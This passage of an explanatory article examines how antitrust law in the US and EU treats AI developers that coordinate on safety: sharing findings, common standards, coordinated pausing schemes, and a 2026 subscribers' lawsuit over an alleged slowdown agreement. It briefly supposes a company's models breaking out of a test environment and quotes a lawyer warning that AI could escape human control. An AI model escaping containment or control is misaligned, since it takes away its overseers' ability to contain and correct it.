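The economic argument for pacing is similar to the one the engineers made. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivalry itself makes developers go too fast. Better evidence for that claim would not help a developer that used it as a defence, because the Court did not reject the engineers' argument for lack of evidence.

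Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies than to the engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, so the cases differ mainly in the scale of the harm. A judge who took that scale seriously would still have to explain why the companies, rather than Congress, should decide how much competition is safe. When the NCAA defended its limits on benefits for student athletes in 2021, partly on social grounds, the Supreme Court told it to take that argument to Congress.

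### From shared findings to a joint pause

Most cooperation on safety carries much less legal risk than a pause. The table's assessments of the three kinds of pause follow Felstead, and the other two are based on how courts have treated similar agreements in other industries.

| Form of cooperation | What the companies agree to do | Likely treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses alone | Nothing | No agreement, so no case | Very low |
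| Sharing safety findings | Exchange test results and accident reports | Rule of reason | Low, unless they also share release plans or prices |
| Common safety standards | Use the same tests or reach the same level | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Pause when the auditor says so | Uncertain | Considerable |
| Binding joint pause | Stop developing or releasing models together | Probably illegal per se | Very high |

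If OpenAI explains to Google how its models broke out of a test environment, Google can prevent a similar escape, and neither company sells less as a result. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such exchanges, along with joint testing and pooled resources, among the ways cooperation could reduce catastrophic risk. The danger is that the companies also learn each other's release dates or prices. A developer that knows its rival will release nothing before June can slow its own work until then, even if nobody has proposed a slowdown. The companies can reduce this risk by removing such details from what they share, or by sending the information through an independent body.

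Common standards are also normal in many industries, but companies have misused them. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, faced new competition from plastic conduit, which they said was a fire hazard. Before a 1980 vote on America's model code for electrical safety, they recruited people to join the standards association and vote against plastic. The Supreme Court later held that they could be liable under antitrust law. An AI standard that only the largest developers could afford to meet, or that no open-weight model could pass, would invite suspicion that it too was meant to exclude competitors.

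For pausing itself, Felstead analyses a detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett called coordinated pausing:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and stop developing similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

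The third step creates most of the legal risk, because a test failure at one company reduces the output of another. There is no agreement, and little risk, if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, but developers that sign a pausing agreement have promised one another to supply less.

Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but not legally safe. The developers never have to speak to one another, but each would sign only because it expected the others to sign too. Courts have seen this pattern in other industries and call it a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which a company in the middle passes on promises between competitors.

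A narrower contract, under which the auditor can stop only a model that has failed a test, would carry less legal risk. Suppose that company A's model fails a test for helping to make biological weapons before company B's model has taken it. B could continue until its own test, so any pause would depend on what B's model can do rather than on A's result. The drawback is that B might keep developing the same dangerous capability for several more months.

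### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

Felstead observes that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also establish the existence and terms of a possibly illegal agreement. Plaintiffs usually struggle to show that competitors agreed to anything, but a signed document with thresholds, inspectors and penalties would provide most of the proof.

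Price cartels need the same features for the same reason. The formulas for the repeated game between companies A and B would not change if "careful" meant charging a high price and "rushing" meant cutting it. The two kinds of cooperation differ in who benefits, but a court applying the per se rule does not consider that difference.

Legal risk also makes a pause less stable. In that game, if a rival notices cheating after one quarter, the promise holds when companies put a weight of at least 0.5 on next quarter's profit. Suppose that being careful together exposes each company to antitrust claims with an expected cost of 0.5 per quarter, and that a company stops adding to this cost once it rushes. Each company then earns 2.5 from cooperating instead of 3, and the required weight rises to 0.75. At an expected cost of 1, each company earns 2 from cooperating, the same as when both rush, so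 no promise can hold.

American courts do not enforce agreements that break antitrust law. If an agreement to slow down broke that law, company A could not ask a judge to make company B keep its word, so the companies could not use a contract to commit themselves as they normally would.

Even if a pause would eventually survive in court, a developer's lawyers might advise against it because they would have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, copycat lawsuits and state attorneys general who need not follow the federal government's lead. According to an earlier Lawfare article, the mere impression that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies from cooperation that would be legal.

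### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which sells Grok). *Buist v. Anthropic* makes a single claim, under section 1. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

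The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes Amodei's call for "industry-wide coordination" and his remark that companies could slow down without sacrificing commercial advantage. It also quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", Altman's agreement that "we need to pace the frontier", and his statement two days later that progress should be slower than it could be.

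The plaintiffs also allege that representatives of the companies had met regularly since July. Part of this allegation rests on a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had been engaging with the other two companies for several weeks.

In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the plaintiffs present Amodei's request for legal protection as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof that they intended to. A court may not find this persuasive, since a careful company would also ask before doing something that might be illegal. But using the request this way gives other executives a reason to keep such questions private, which would make safety cooperation harder for the public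 to follow.

The plaintiffs and the companies share much of the same fear about AI but disagree about who should act on it. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it does not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also accept the companies' right to ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could escape human control and kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" govern its safety.

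Antitrust plaintiffs usually point to a price increase. These subscribers say they will pay the same price for a model that has improved less than it would have under competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge" in their complaint. Suppose competition would have made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 more each month. Over a year, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million. That is about two days of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate, so an order forbidding coordination might matter more to the companies than the money.

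To prove the $1, the plaintiffs would need to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. They would also have to separate its effect from that of OpenAI's training pauses, which followed failures in its own systems. The complaint concedes that the slowdown has not yet affected any product, because development takes months, but alleges that the agreement has already changed the companies' plans.

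The hardest part of the lawsuit may be proving that the companies made an agreement. Altman's reply to the essay contained only one specific commitment, which concerned outside evaluators, not speed. Nobody said how much slower the companies would go or for how long. This vagueness made the public statements a poor basis for pacing, but it now helps the companies in court. However, American courts do not require a formal contract to find an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had received the same written proposal, knew that the others had received it too, and went along with it.

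The companies' next steps could therefore decide the case. If OpenAI and Google followed Anthropic's six-week training delay with similar delays, supporters of pacing would see proof that voluntary restraint can spread, but the subscribers' lawyers would treat the same delays as proof of the agreement.

When Levine updated his account on 3 October, none of the four companies had answered the complaint and no court had approved the case as a class action. The companies' answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

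### A waiver, guidance or neither

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between the companies, "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. They can both be right because they were talking about different steps. OpenAI needs no waiver to invite in outside evaluators, since it can do so without an agreement with its competitors. A shared limit on the speed of progress would require such an agreement, which a waiver for conversations alone would not cover.

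Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports David Sacks's view that the companies should slow down if they want to and stop asking for favours in return. He would rely on product liability, not government approval of new models, to make them careful. Sacks is right that the law already lets each company slow down alone, but he does not address the reason they give for not doing so, which is that a lone company loses ground and achieves little.

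Critics of corporate power reach the same conclusion as Sacks for different reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Their suspicion has some basis, since an exemption broad enough to allow a slowdown could also allow the leading companies to agree to protect their positions. A narrow exemption could exclude agreements on prices, customers and release dates, but excluding release dates would limit its usefulness for pacing.

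In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. It quotes the experts without naming them or saying how many held each view, so it shows the range of their opinions better than the balance.

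One contributor warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition, because the agencies lack the expertise and *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. That contributor still wanted guidance, because it is easier to correct than a statute. A third argued for regulation in advance, because the major developers have shown they lack the incentives to manage the risk themselves.

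These remedies differ in whom they protect a company against, and in whether anybody has to slow down.

| Remedy | Who can grant it | Protects against federal enforcers | Protects against customers' lawsuits | Makes companies slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter approving a specific plan | Justice Department or FTC | Mostly | No | No |
| General guidelines | Both agencies | Partly | No, though judges may consult them | No |
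| Exemption | Congress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law requiring a pause | Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third and fourth columns show why a friendly regulator cannot give Amodei what he wants. In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the four subscribers could still sue. Informal support from the White House offers even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a scheme by oil companies did not give the companies immunity. Trump's signature on the September accord would not protect the AI companies if their regular meetings on standards turned into talks about slowing down.

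A letter is still useful for a modest plan, such as a shared accident database, if it comes quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer some requests within seven days. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues allow more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

Older statutes provide some of that room. A 1984 law requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. It suits joint research on safety but not an agreement to stop research on capabilities. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors in the interest of national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It could in principle cover a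 pause, but the administration has dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors and would have to change its mind.

Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. That would protect the exchange of safety findings, which is already the least legally risky kind of cooperation, but it would do little to protect an agreement to pause development.

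### What the agencies and Congress have done

The two agencies began reconsidering their general guidance before the dispute over pacing started. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them (Mercatus Center comment). Several replies asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead. In July the agencies were still revising the guidelines (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)), and in November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on safety.

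Officials have since sounded doubtful about cooperation, but not hostile to all of it. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. The two requests are less contradictory than he implies, because a company that wants a common rule might reasonably ask for a law and also for the freedom to make its own arrangement in case the law never comes. Another senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

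Republican senator Josh Hawley said at a congressional hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. In their complaint, the four subscribers rely on the fact that no such exemption exists.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required every frontier developer to stop when its model crossed a specified threshold, the companies would be following the law rather than conspiring. Penalties would also address the problem of trust by binding companies that might otherwise cheat. Developers could lobby for such a law together, because American courts protect joint lobbying from antitrust liability even when its aim is to restrict competition. But Congress would have to define the threshold and decide who declares that a model has crossed it, and Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law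 was coming. The Senate draft from September would let the government block certain unsafe models, a narrower power than ordering the whole industry to wait.

### Would European law allow it?

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where competition law also covers foreign companies whose agreements take effect in the EU. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". Under that article, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

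The maximum fine for an unlawful agreement to pause is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, at its August revenue rate, that would be $6.5 billion, more than three times the largest fine a developer faces for breaking its duties under the AI Act. A developer that considered only fines would therefore worry more about joining such an agreement than about the safety of its models.

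Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains a written exception that is open in principle to any agreement. The companies must prove that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. A developer could therefore at least present the argument that was unavailable to the American engineers.

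In the late 1990s, for example, almost all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers agreed to stop making their least energy-efficient models. This limited output and removed some of the cheapest machines from the shops. The European Commission approved the agreement because buyers would save on electricity, and it estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

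The Commission's 2023 guidelines have a chapter on sustainability agreements of this kind. They define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but they do not mention AI safety. They also say that companies may need to cooperate when the first one to act responsibly would lose business. AI developers give the same reason why they cannot pause alone.

A joint pause would still have difficulty meeting the four conditions. Under the guidelines, benefits to society count only if the people who receive them largely overlap with the product's customers. This may be less of a problem for AI than for most products because AI has so many users. But the companies would also need evidence of how much danger the pause removed, and estimates of catastrophic risk vary enormously. They would have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as shared testing,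 would not be enough. And if all the leading developers paused together, they would suspend the kind of competition that matters most in their industry, even if they still competed on price.

European courts also recognise a separate public-interest ground for allowing agreements that restrict competition. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. In December 2023 the court clarified that this ground does not apply to agreements whose purpose is to restrict competition. An agreement to pause would probably be one of these, so the companies would have to rely on the four conditions.

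Europe's top competition enforcer does not seem eager to interpret them loosely. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* gives the enforcer's view in its title and reports concern about the need to regulate AI companies. An agreement that removed only the most dangerous models from the market, as the manufacturers did with their least efficient washing machines, would have a better chance of approval than one that stopped all development for six months.
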